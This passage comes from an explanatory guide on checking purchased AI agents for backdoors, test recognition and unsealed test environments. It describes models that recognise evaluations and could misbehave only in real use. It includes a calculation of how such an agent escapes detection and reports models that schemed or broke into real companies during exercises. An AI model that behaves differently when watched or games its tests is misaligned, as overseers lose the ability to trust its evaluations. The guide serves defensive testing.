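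The defender can use the scanner without knowing the attacker's goal, but its last step needs a way to detect a change in the model's output. The fixed sentence was detectable because replies to different prompts were unusually similar, while detecting the insecure code required a separate program that looks for security flaws. For the shop's agent, someone would have to add a test for suspicious tool calls.

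Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the scanner is designed mainly for fixed phrases and that an attacker could train the backdoor to ignore near-copies of the phrase. Triggers defined by meaning are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation idea on a model whose backdoor responds to users who seem obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor. The signal was clearly weak, though the test used a single sampling setting and so doesn't reproduce the whole scanner. Qin, Hua and colleagues searched models' internals for triggers of this kind, already knowing what the backdoor did. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

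A buyer who has the model's files can test its backdoor scanner before relying on it. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) provides about 800 backdoored models for this purpose, with different triggers, goals and model sizes. A malware scan is not a substitute for a backdoor scan. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that malware scanning looks for harmful code in the model's files, whereas a backdoor of this kind is learned behaviour.

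Some robot controllers are built on models that take a camera picture and a written instruction and produce movements. A trigger could be an object, a phrase or both together, and if the model can read, a sign in view could also contain an injected instruction. The methods above don't transfer easily to these controllers. Microsoft's scanner recovers text, so it would probably miss a trigger that is an object, and it's much harder to judge whether a request justifies one small arm movement than whether it justifies sending a file. Trying 200 objects with 200 phrases on a real robot, at one minute each, would take about 28 days, so most of this search would have to happen in a simulator, which may behave differently from the real robot and its surroundings.

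### Agents that recognise a test

In the attacks described so far, the attacker has to add something to the agent's input. A language model may also detect signs that it is being tested, such as invented names, unusually neat tasks or an empty mailbox, which researchers call evaluation awareness. An agent that behaves well only when it detects a test is like a backdoored agent whose trigger is the appearance of real use, which is missing throughout the test. An attacker could plant this behaviour, but it can also arise without anyone planting it.

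*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier measurements of models reasoning about being tested. In 2025 the evaluation company Apollo Research found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. Anthropic later reported that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Work published in 2026 found that training for capability alone led OpenAI's o3 to begin reasoning about how it was being tested. These counts miss models that recognise a test without mentioning it.

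Li and colleagues therefore showed 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use to 12 models, and asked which kind each one was. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model in each supplier's family did best, so later releases may well do better. But an agent in the middle of a task has neither the finished transcript nor the direct question that these models were given. Many of the tests were also short quiz-style questions, which are easier to recognise than a realistic customer complaint.

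A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study that compared how often models complied with requests when they seemed to be observed and when they didn't. The difference was above one percentage point in only five of 25 models. This is reassuring about models that nobody has tampered with, but an attacker can train a model to behave differently when it is tested. The model may already have the information it needs to recognise a test. In all six models that *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined, a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the models' internal activations.

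An agent doesn't have to recognise every test to evade the check. Suppose it scores each situation for how real it looks, the scores for tests and real tasks follow bell curves of equal width, and the score separates the two with an AUROC of 0.89. If the agent misbehaves only above a score that one test in 10,000 reaches, it will still misbehave in about 2.4% of real tasks. A defender who ran 200 independent tests would have only a 2% chance of seeing it misbehave. With 1,000 real tasks a day, it would misbehave about 24 times a day.

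The buyer's best response is to make the test as much like real use as possible. The shop could replay real conversations, with the customers' permission and changed names, or let the agent propose actions on live requests while a person carries out the work. It could also give another language model transcripts from both tests and real work, and ask which are which. If that model can tell them apart, the agent under test might be able to as well. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that one professional evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

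### Sealing the test

A realistic test of an agent with tools can do real damage, so the test environment has to be sealed as well as clean. Nothing the agent does during the test should be able to affect anyone outside that environment.

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three companies during security exercises. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026), the test environments should have been isolated, but a misunderstanding with an outside evaluation partner had left them connected to the internet. Nobody had planted a backdoor in the models. Their task was to break into simulated networks, and their prompts stated that they had no internet access. In some runs, the models mistook a real company for part of the exercise, so believing that it is in a test can also make an agent less careful.

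Anthropic found these incidents by reviewing 141,006 runs. Six runs were involved, according to SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*. At that rate, a buyer who ran 1,000 tests would have about a 4% chance of seeing such a run, so seeing none is poor evidence that the environment is sealed. A security manager quoted by SC Media recommends blocking all outgoing connections by default and recording every attempt. The shop should test the block before the agent arrives by trying to reach an outside address from the same machine.

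The record of blocked attempts also helps find backdoors. The shop can put invented passwords and customer records in the test system and check whether the agent tries to send them anywhere. But a complete block might reveal the test to the agent. A simulated outside server that accepts the data and keeps it inside the test system would be harder to notice.

### When the agent changes after the check

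The buyer can use a hash to confirm that a model file on its own computer hasn't changed. If the model runs on the supplier's server, it can change at any time, and the buyer has to trust the supplier about which version is answering.

The shop could send the same test questions every week and compare the answers, but this mostly detects ordinary updates. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), which plants backdoors by editing a model's weights, warns that small changes in normal answers don't rule out a backdoor. Examining the weights could reveal the edits even without a clean copy for comparison, but the shop doesn't have the weights.

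The agent can also change while the model stays the same. Many agents keep a memory of earlier conversations or load "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts for particular jobs. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) points out that a malicious skill or memory entry can stay inactive until a particular prompt or situation triggers it, like a backdoor in the model. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds that if agents install skills automatically from a shared registry, one malicious skill can spread to all of them. A scan of the model's weights can't detect malicious skills or memory entries.

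The buyer can activate a backdoor by accident. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites an attack in which further training of the model is the trigger. A shop that checked a downloaded model and then trained it on its product catalogue would have run the check before activating the backdoor.

A buyer that needs a fixed agent should therefore choose a model it can run itself, and customise it before checking it. The check should cover the finished version, including its instructions and skills. The buyer should also turn off automatic installation and clear the memory the agent built up during testing. If the buyer has to rent the model, the contract can require notice of every update, so that the buyer can repeat its tests before putting the new version into use. The tool-call monitor should keep running in either case, since the supplier may not report every change.
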